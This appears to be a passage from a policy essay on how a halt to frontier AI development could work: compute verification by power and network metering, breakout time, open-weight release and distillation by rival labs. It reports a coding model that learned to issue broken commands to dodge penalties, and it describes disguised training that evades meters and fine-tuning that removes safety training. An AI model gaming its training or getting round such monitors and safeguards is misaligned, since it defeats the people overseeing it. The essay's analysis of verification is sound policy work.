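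Emergency powers also tend to last. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. A deadline that the same official can extend alone offers little protection. Finke's agreement is stricter because an extension requires the members' consent, but a single member might then be able to end a halt that was still needed by refusing. Finke suggests the members could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough to extend the halt.

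Waiting for proof can mean acting too late. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed a past acceleration only after it happened, and OpenAI learned what its models could do to Hugging Face only after they had done it. One reasonable compromise is to let a single qualified body stop training for a few weeks on a credible warning, and to require stronger evidence and more people's agreement for each extension. Withdrawing a model from users should require separate evidence that the model itself is causing or enabling the danger. Under that rule, a company that lost control of an unreleased system would have to stop developing it at once, but its customers could keep using an older model that played no part in the incident.

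## Whether using existing models helps to build the next ones

A company that stops training but keeps serving an older model has halted development only if its customers' use of that model does not help build a stronger one. In 2026, use contributes to development in several ways, some of which are much easier to separate from ordinary use than others.

### What companies learn from customers

Since August 2025, Anthropic has let people on its consumer plans choose whether it can train on their conversations. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) says that taking part will help future Claude models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. The change does not apply to business customers or to software that calls the model directly. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that Google said in July 2026 it would train on photos and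 other material people upload through Search unless they opt out.

Cursor, which sells a coding tool, uses customers' reactions to train its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from users' sessions, and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it. In a comparison of versions, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

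Those gains are modest, but the model that Cursor's customers use can change several times a day, so a halt would have to freeze it at one version. The AI Futures Project's ban on training with customer data would require this. An auditor could check compliance by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights from the first day with later ones, since any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. The auditor would also have to check that no stored conversations reach a training system.

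The ban would need to outlast the halt, because Anthropic keeps conversations for five years when users agree to let it train on them. Anything it collected during a two-year halt would still be there when training resumed. It could not delete everything, because it needs some records to detect misuse.

Engineers also learn from watching a model in use, and no rule about data prevents that. Cursor's model Composer once learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training system discarded attempts with broken commands instead of penalising them. Cursor noticed this and corrected the system. During a halt, engineers could collect such lessons and save them for the next model.

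### Data from other firms

Frontier developers also buy help with training. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which works for Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now does mostly reinforcement learning. This shows strong demand for outside help, but not how much of the training material comes from AI models.

The AI Futures Project's proposed ban on buying AI-generated data would be hard to enforce when a customer produces the data with the company's own model. The company would record an ordinary sale of its service, and the customer might give it the data for free or in exchange for a discount. Auditors would therefore have to examine the data the company receives as well as its invoices.

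They would also struggle to tell which data came from AI, since people hired to write examples may use chatbots. A simpler rule would forbid companies to acquire any new training data during a halt, except for safety repairs. This would do companies little harm, since they could not train on the data during the halt anyway.

### Training that looks like service

Reinforcement learning is harder to separate from use because the model has to produce many attempts for the training system to score. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which producing these attempts took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long answers, over 90% of training time. In the paper's own smaller tests, it took 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned at length.

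Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that major gains in capability were coming from using more compute for this kind of training. A rule that permitted all inference and banned only what looks like conventional training could leave most of it unrestricted.

An inspector with access to the software could still recognise when a model is being run for training. After each update, the training system sends new weights to the machines that generate the model's attempts at training tasks. It also records the probability that the model gave to each token, which must agree with the training software's own calculation. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, training requests also arrive in large bursts, unlike ordinary customer traffic. The inspector could look for these signs and try to match each request to a paying customer.

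A limit on the number of operations allows more chip time for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the middle of each range, a company could use its chips for twice as long on reinforcement learning as on pretraining before reaching the same limit.

### Models as researchers

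Models in use also help to design and write their successors. IFP reports that in one of Anthropic's long-running experiments, its models were significantly better at speeding up the training of an AI model than people given the same amount of time. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could do all AI research by 2028.

A company could keep existing models from helping to build the next ones by barring its staff from using models for AI research, or by allowing only old ones. But auditors who read the models' records to check compliance would see company secrets. The AI Futures Project suggests giving much of the auditing to AIs, because operators can wipe an AI's memory afterwards.

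Such inspections would still be needed if a rule required each company to sell all its computing power to outside customers. A company's staff could no longer run its models, but they could buy access to a competitor's. Two rivals could each obey the rule while their engineers used each other's models for research, so the ban has to cover what researchers do with any model.

### More thinking without more training

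A finished model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. If it spends more computing time on a problem, it can try several approaches and check its work. *The Inference Gap* describes how a developer could keep a training run below a legal limit and make up for it with more computing time when the model is in use.

Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before, however long they ran. A halt on training would therefore still hold back some abilities. Epoch AI also notes that the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly, so many people may later be able to afford work that only a rich customer can afford at the start of a halt.

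It makes more sense to distinguish the purposes of inference, as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* does, than to cap the compute spent on one task. When an outside user pays for a better answer, the inference is part of the access that a halt is meant to preserve, but inference that a developer uses inside a training programme should count towards the limit on training. A regulator could enforce a cap on each task by checking the provider's billing records, but customers might split a large task into many small ones, and the cap would also frustrate people with hard medical or engineering problems.

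### What a meter can tell

Outsiders may be able to detect training from a chip's power use, because each update to the weights leaves a recognisable pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second samples from one Nvidia H200 chip running seventeen language models and twenty-five other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% when training was disguised in some ways the software had not learned, although a second test restored it to at least 98%.

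Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead used a monitor that learned what permitted work looked like on a particular chip and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of banned training. Over 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained such training. On the test day, it also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds.

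This method depends on a baseline recording that includes all permitted work and no secret training. If inspectors forget to record some type of permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms and they soon notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors therefore need to control the recording. They can also test the monitor with known training, but Kimpson found a case in which the monitor passed this test and still missed hidden training.

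False alarms would be a problem at scale. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but inspectors would still have to combine evidence from many chips before searching a building. A wider measurement may help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter outside the chips could detect training hidden in declared inference, and that over a long run it caught most disguised attempts within a day.

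Traffic between machines can also help show whether they are training a model or running one. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) compared training with inference on two connected machines. Training sent about a gigabyte a second between them, roughly 100,000 times as much as inference, which averaged about ten kilobytes a second. A training method designed to communicate less often still produced easily detectable bursts. Among the inference tasks, image generation came closest to the paper's proposed limit of one megabyte a second, with peaks of 700 kilobytes.

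In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying a chip's work by its power use would probably be difficult if a government was trying to cheat. These results are more encouraging, but none of the experiments tested that case. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used only four chips, and they warn that an operator could easily falsify readings from their software. They also doubt that a limit on traffic would stop reinforcement learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become too similar for rules to rely on the distinction between them.

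Even a perfect training detector would miss some AI development, because a chip running a model that is designing a new training method is doing inference. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* says that checking only the proportion of training to inference would probably not be enough to catch secret development. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the data that enters and leaves groups of chips, then checking random samples in an isolated facility. This could show which model ran and whether the use was permitted, but customers would have to trust that their work stayed private.

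### A customer who does AI research

Suppose a company obeys the strictest rule and uses all its chips to serve customers. A start-up buys a tenth of this capacity and has the model invent better ways to train AI. Some of the company's chips are now doing frontier research, but the company still passes every check because the weights have not changed, the requests come from a paying outsider, and the meters show inference.

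If the start-up tests the ideas by training models on rented chips, it is a developer and the company is its supplier. The start-up could find chips to rent. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A smaller company can also produce a strong model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an open-weight model from Moonshot, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding for a fraction of the price.

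Whether a halt applies to the start-up depends on how lawmakers write it. Amodei's proposed law covers companies at or near the frontier, so it might not apply until the start-up already had a powerful model. The MIRI treaty limits training runs no matter who conducts them, so it would stop the start-up from training a large model. But suppose the start-up runs only small experiments and sells the company a method that cuts the cost of training by two-thirds. A limit on large training runs would not prevent this, and the company could use the method as soon as the halt ended.

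Stopping developers from using existing models to build the next ones would require either restrictions on the research itself or a rule about what customers may do with hosted models. Anthropic's restriction on using Fable 5 to build competing models showed that a provider can detect some of this work, and the backlash showed that customers resent such rules. During an emergency, a regulator could require providers to refuse help only with large-scale research on general-purpose models, which would not affect students and most programmers. Providers would then have to share enough information to notice a customer who divided the work among several of them.

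### Do AI researchers still need chips to experiment?

Barnett argues that once a model can automate AI research, governments must restrict its use as well as the training of new models. Such a model could discover more efficient training methods through inference alone, which would make a limit on training compute ineffective much sooner.

Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can substantially help to develop a harmful one, even if it could not cause a catastrophe itself. Authorities would have to detect banned uses of such a model or ensure that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to monitor small clusters that could run it. On this view, today's models are not yet in this category, so people could keep using them.

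The opposing argument is that even brilliant researchers have to test their ideas, and a halt would take away the chips they need. Companies' use of compute supports this. In the AI Futures Project's example of a company, capability research and training use more than three times as much compute as customers do. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that a significant amount of chip use goes to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic's models now write most of its code, yet METR found that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was only about twice as fast as before, which suggests that something other than coding was holding it back.

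METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration. But Anthropic's researchers had plenty of chips throughout, so the finding is weak evidence of what they could do without those chips.

The dispute is about whether AI labour can replace experimental compute. Let L be the amount of research labour and C the compute for experiments, each as a multiple of its level before a halt. In Tadepalli's rough formula for the speed of progress, L^0.55 × C^0.45, more of one can make up for less of the other. For inputs that replace each other poorly, economists use a different kind of formula, such as 1 ÷ (0.55/L + 0.45/C). This second formula is only an illustration and isn't based on measurements of AI research. The table assumes that a halt leaves researchers with a tenth of their former compute.

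| Research labour | Speed if labour replaces compute well | Speed if it replaces compute poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 35% | 20% |
| 10 times as much | 126% | 22% |
| 100 times as much | 447% | 22% |

In the middle column, a tenfold increase in labour would more than cancel the effect of the halt. In the last column, even unlimited labour would leave progress below a quarter of its former speed. Barnett's conclusion is urgent if the middle column is closer to the truth, but can wait if the last column is. Existing evidence cannot show which is closer, because companies have been increasing AI labour and compute together.

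An experiment could test whether AI labour can replace compute in AI research. Several teams would get the same model and a tenth of the usual compute for experiments, but some would run ten times as many copies of the model. After three months, auditors would train models of equal size with each team's methods and measure how much compute those methods saved. AI labour would be replacing compute well if the teams with more copies had progressed about 3.5 times as far as the others, while compute would be the bottleneck if they had progressed only about a tenth further. The auditors' training runs would have to be fairly large, since some methods help only in large runs.

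Governments could also learn from a real slowdown if auditors kept measuring companies' internal models. The AI Futures Project proposes this, partly using private tests that companies cannot prepare for. Rapid progress under a tight limit would strongly suggest that Barnett is right, but the limit would already be failing by the time auditors saw that progress.

### Breakout time

A halt could also set its limits by how long a cheater would need to build something dangerous. Nuclear negotiators call this the breakout time. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments could respond if it broke the agreement. For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled and well-funded team needed to get from the permitted models and chips to a dangerous model. The halt would begin before this became shorter than the time governments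 needed to discover and stop the team.

In one version of the idea, from September 2026, the target is an estimated breakout time of two to three years, so that the true time is likely to be at least one year. This version defines a dangerous model as one that can improve itself without people or enable a biological weapons attack. Authorities could lengthen the breakout time by limiting how many chips anyone may hold or lowering the capability of the best permitted model. If someone published a much more efficient training method, authorities would tighten one of these limits.

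Unlike a fixed limit on training, this approach accounts for the fact that better models help researchers build the next one faster. The breakout time can therefore shrink faster as the permitted models improve. Enriched uranium, by comparison, does not help anyone enrich more uranium.

How much existing models help also depends on how well research labour can replace compute, which is disputed. Suppose a team working at full speed would need 18 months to build a dangerous model, and a halt cuts its compute for experiments to a tenth. With the same amount of research labour, Tadepalli's formula gives a breakout time of a little over four years. If existing models supply ten times as much labour, the breakout time falls to about 14 months. But if labour replaces compute poorly, the breakout time is nearly seven years even with the extra labour. An authority could not choose a safe limit with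 much confidence while the estimates varied this widely.

The September version favours destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and the Fable and Mythos 5.1 models, because they would help a secret team too much. Existing users would then lose the access that other plans for a halt try to preserve. Taking away chips or refusing large-scale AI research requests would harm ordinary users less and should come first. But refusals would not restrain a government or company that already held the weights. If even a small supply of chips left the breakout time too short, the authority would have to withdraw the model as well.

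## Whether a model can be stopped once its weights are public

No government order can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Governments may still be able to halt the development of new models, because training one at the frontier takes thousands of chips that inspectors can find.

### How fast a model spreads

Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The table shows how long it takes to send one copy over a link running at full speed.

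| Link speed | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second, as in many homes | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds |

A single server on a ten-gigabit link could send six copies of a one-terabyte model in the 90 minutes that the US government reportedly gave Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. If everyone with a copy kept sending it to one new person at a time over a one-gigabit link, the number of copies would double every 2 hours 13 minutes, growing from one to more than 1,000 within a day.

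Meta offered its first Llama model only to people who applied, but the weights leaked to the public on 3 March 2023. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, then published Llama 2 openly that July.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update had made the hosted GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

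Barnett estimates that running a model takes only a few chips, compared with 10,000 or more to train one, but "a few" is low for the largest open models. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. If those were H100s, that would be four times the 16 that the MIRI treaty leaves unmonitored. But 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, just enough to hold a one-terabyte model, so a hidden cluster could run one for a small group of users.

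### What remains possible after release

Developers and governments still have some options, but each of them reaches only some users.

| Measure | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the weights from hosting sites | Casual downloads | Private copies and other sites |
| Forbidding cloud companies to run the model | Large-scale use of rented chips | Private clusters, foreign clouds and disguised copies |
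| Purchasing bans and trade restrictions | Public agencies and law-abiding companies | Criminals and most foreign users |
| Publishing a safer version | Users who choose to install it | Anyone who prefers the old one |
| Tracing which model someone used | Investigations after an attack | Preventing the attack |
| Repairing software and other weak points | Attacks with any model, open or closed | Weak points that nobody repairs in time |

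Hosting sites could take down a banned model, but Casper and colleagues write that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Control over cloud companies may matter more, because a criminal group that wanted to run thousands of AI agents at once would probably have to rent the chips, and a cloud company could check its machines for the banned model.

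American officials have considered several of these measures for Chinese models. In July 2026 they were discussing purchasing restrictions and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the department had not done so by mid-October. Even a complete ban would not have removed the copies people already had. China has no better way to recall them, because its rules on public AI services do not apply to copies held abroad.

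Fixing software flaws is the only measure that works against someone who already has the weights and ignores the law. In July the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to collect flaws found with AI, check them and pass them to the organisations that need to act. Commey notes that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone was fixing the flaws.

### Removing safeguards, and training that resists it

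Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the classifiers and account bans that protect a hosted model. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and a user can undo that by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples.

Casper and colleagues found that attacks that alter a model's weights undo ordinary safety training within dozens of small adjustments, or steps. Researchers who design more resistant methods often report that these withstand thousands of training examples, but the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. People have already made thousands of open text models with safeguards disabled.

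Refusals did little to hinder the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) when it tested the hacking abilities of leading open models in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered pretraining data to remove material useful for biological weapons, and the resulting models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, although it also removed many harmless documents.

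Ten thousand steps may not be much of an obstacle, since Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be harder, though nobody knows by how much. The filtered model could also answer dangerous questions when someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An open model with a search tool might find such a paper by itself.

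Hacking is particularly hard to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to do so by removing security-related data from two stages of training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the company's own test on real software flaws, a version trained without this filtering could exploit 90.5% of the flaws, the released version 81%, and the older K3 33.3%. The filtering therefore reduced the model's hacking ability somewhat, but the released version was still much better at hacking than K3.

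These methods are worth using because they make casual misuse harder, but none of them comes close to replacing the ability to withdraw a model.

### Building new models from public weights

Training a frontier model from scratch requires a large data centre, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. A halt on large training runs would therefore stop open-weight developers as effectively as closed ones, if their governments took part.

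Public weights give other developers a head start because someone else has already paid for the pretraining. K3.1 Pro shows how much a model can improve with further training. Moonshot's Kimi announcement describes it as K3 with much more post-training, not a new base model. Anyone else with K3's weights and enough chips could attempt something similar, as Cursor did when it built its coding model on one of Moonshot's models.

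Retraining more of a model takes more chips. As a rule of thumb, a common training method needs 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, one of the numbers that make up the weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so fully retraining it this way would take about 45 terabytes, or the memory of 560 H100s. That is 35 times the MIRI treaty's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters. A cluster at that limit could fully retrain a model of only about 80 billion parameters. It could also train a small add-on for a much larger model, which takes little more memory than running the model. An add-on may be enough to remove safeguards or teach a narrow skill, but it is much less likely to produce a new frontier model.

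A treaty would be easier to break if weights were public. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s could reach MIRI's limit on further training of an existing model in about ten weeks, but would take two years to reach the limit on training a new one. A limit on large runs would still stop new base models and probably a full retraining of K3. It would be weaker against someone secretly improving a medium-sized public model.

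Once a model's weights are public, an authority can no longer restrict the model, so it can lengthen breakout time only by restricting chips. The stronger the best public model is when a halt begins, the tighter the chip limits must be, and the more they will affect universities and small companies.

### How far open models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open model, K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

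Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026 on its general index of capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. For hacking, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October, using different tests.

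| Measure | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, best open model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General index, best US open model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| General index, average (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

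The 93-day figure is probably at the low end. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and *how far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The figure also depends on the date. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. All these measures leave out unreleased closed models, so the lag behind the true frontier is greater.

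### Using the lag to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before an open model can exploit them. A government could lengthen this period by asking developers to delay publishing their weights.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that this works. A defender succeeds by putting a protection in place before the weights become public and before an attacker gets an equivalent model some other way, for instance by stealing one. If defenders complete such protections at a rate of μ a year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ a year, and the window lasts τ years, the chance is

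μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In Commey's example, attackers need a little over a year on average to find a substitute, so λ is 0.95. The table compares two kinds of defender at that rate. All the rates are illustrative assumptions.

| Time before public release | Defender who needs about 5 months on average | Defender who needs 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 42% | 11% |
| 177 days | 59% | 17% |
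| One year | 70% | 26% |

A fast defender with 93 days does better than a slow one with a year, so spending on faster repairs might achieve more than a longer delay. But many important defenders are slow. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the research group SaferAI notes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, is more hopeful and argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. That is plausible for a flaw in shared software, where one repair can protect everyone who installs it, but less so for a hospital with old equipment that nobody can update.

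#### If only the closed companies stop

A halt that covered only the closed companies would use up this preparation time. Suppose they had all stopped on 3 December 2026 while open-weight developers carried on. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release, and Ergo was 175 days behind. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so with similar lags an open model would match it between mid-January and early May 2027. After that, new capabilities would appear first in models that anyone could download, and defenders would get no advance warning from closed models. Catching up might take longer if open developers depend on newer closed models to learn from.

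A halt on closed development alone could make the world less safe within months. If the halt also covered open developers near the frontier, no large new capability would appear on either side, and defenders could catch up.

Moonshot, an open developer, has a principle that might help. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that it considers K3.1 Pro weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot kept to this during a freeze, its releases would stop at about the level of the last closed models. But the promise is voluntary, and Maier points out that outsiders cannot check the comparison.

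### Do the replies hold for a dangerous model?

Defenders of open weights can say that today's open models are below the danger threshold. Barnett, who favours a halt, agrees that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. AISI's tests partly support this. GLM-5.2, the best open model it had tested by July, got stuck around step 11 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. More recent models are stronger, and K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's hacking test is less reassuring. The defence also covers only present models, so it cannot justify publishing one above the threshold. If open models remain three to seven months behind closed ones, governments would have about that long to act once a closed model became too dangerous to publish.

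Having many copies of a model in circulation also protects its users from whoever has the power to shut it down. The customers who lost Fable 5 in June would have kept a model that ran on their own machines. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa whose phones can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf without a signal. None of these people should have to depend on an official in Washington for access to the models they use.

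But they can do all this with models far below the frontier. If a model could help kill millions of people, scattered copies would protect all its users from being cut off, including the most dangerous. For such a model, it would be better to keep the weights closed and limit officials' power to switch it off, for example by requiring a court to review the decision. People could keep safer open models as a backup in case officials abused that power.

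The reply that holds up best is that closed weights can be stolen. This matters, as Commey shows, because if a hostile state already has an equally capable model, keeping the weights from the public takes nothing from that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. This is true however dangerous the model is.

The risk of theft does not justify publishing the weights. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop a stolen model from spreading beyond a small group, although they would struggle to verify that they had succeeded. Publication would make the model available to every criminal who could not have stolen it. In Commey's model, attackers who have few other ways to get a capability gain almost all of it from a public release. For a catastrophically dangerous model, the risk of theft is a reason to spend more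 on security, and perhaps never to train the model.

### Delayed, conditional and partial release

A developer can sell hosted access first and publish the weights later, which gives it time to see how people misuse the model and to cancel publication if necessary. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Moonshot waited 11 days with K3. K3.1 Pro became available on 23 October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot published its weights about two weeks later. Two weeks is long enough to notice a glaring fault, but not for hospitals and software maintainers to strengthen their defences.

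Commey would tie the wait to results, such as tested repairs and the number of systems that have installed them, rather than to a fixed number of days. In a computer model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, early access for defenders followed by publication was the best policy in 31% of cases. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44%, and permanently closed access in 18%. Commey warns that these shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions, so they don't show how often each policy would be right in practice. But they suggest that a single rule for all models would often be wrong.

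A regulator could also make publication conditional on tests. *Beyond the Binary* proposes several tiers of openness, based on how safe a developer has shown the model to be. The tests would have to include attempts to remove the safeguards, since somebody will try this after release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before publication. The US government's voluntary reviews reportedly do not cover open models yet.

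A published model that has passed a test can still become more dangerous without any action by its developer, because people keep finding new ways to fine-tune models and connect them to other tools. A regulator would need to leave a safety margin for this, because it could not undo a mistaken approval.

A developer could give researchers much deeper hosted access than customers get. They might see the model's full range of probable answers, examine its internal workings and fine-tune it on the developer's servers. Ordinary hosted access is not enough for much of this. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds that the extra information providers supply about closed models generally does not resolve the problems those models pose for research. The developer would also have to promise to keep the same version available so that researchers could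 repeat an experiment a year later. An independent body should decide who gets access, since a developer might turn away its critics.

Technical compromises between hosted and open models are less mature. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody could run it without permission. In experiments on small models, attackers easily reconstructed the missing layers, and nobody knows how much harder this would be with a large model. Producing each answer would also require sending data back and forth between the user and the server, which is slow. A developer could instead encrypt the weights so that they work only with its cooperation, but current methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas K3 has trillions.

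## How long a halt could last while rivals can use the models

A developer can learn a great deal from a rival's hosted model by using it, even without having its weights. If American companies stopped training new models but kept selling access to their existing ones, Chinese developers could keep learning from those models. Continued access makes a halt easier for the public to bear, but it may also shorten the time before the United States has to resume training or lose its lead.

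### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It is a normal technique that frontier companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains.

A trailing developer might start with tasks its own model does badly, such as long programming jobs. It sends them to the stronger model through customer accounts, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the weaker one can learn the method as well as the answer. The developer saves a lot of trial and error but still needs chips and a pretrained model. It also gains less as the gap between the models closes, because a model can learn little from one that is no better at the task.

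In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October the total in Anthropic's disclosures had reached at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a US think tank report. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a news summary, describes a single Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges, over three times that total.

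In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation and calls it the "core" of their development strategy. The document says Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

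Large-scale copying seems well established, but nobody has shown how much of China's progress depends on it. The exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' advisory says DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made advances of their own and that benchmark scores cannot separate these from gains due to distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation across China's AI sector.

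### What the countermeasures cost other users

The agencies recommend that American companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf that the company also bars users in China and, since September 2025, companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities.

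| Countermeasure | How distillers get around it | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for unusual use | Spreading requests over many accounts | Less privacy, and blocks on some heavy users |
| Subtly worsening answers | Testing the answers for quality | Some innocent customers get bad answers without knowing it |
| Sharing information between companies | Using resellers that hide customers' details | More companies see how people use AI |
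| Barring China and Chinese-owned companies | Going through proxies abroad | People with lawful uses lose the service |

Distillers can make each account look ordinary by spreading their queries across many. SCSP reports that Alibaba's operators used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

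Even an accurate detector would flag many innocent customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 ordinary customers. These rates are invented, but real distillers are probably also a small minority.

Worsening the answers is the hardest measure to justify. The advisory says that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such defences, so they may notice the worse answers sooner than a hospital or a student would. Anthropic's customers objected when it secretly weakened Fable 5's answers for some researchers in June. A customer who is openly refused at least knows that something is wrong and can appeal.

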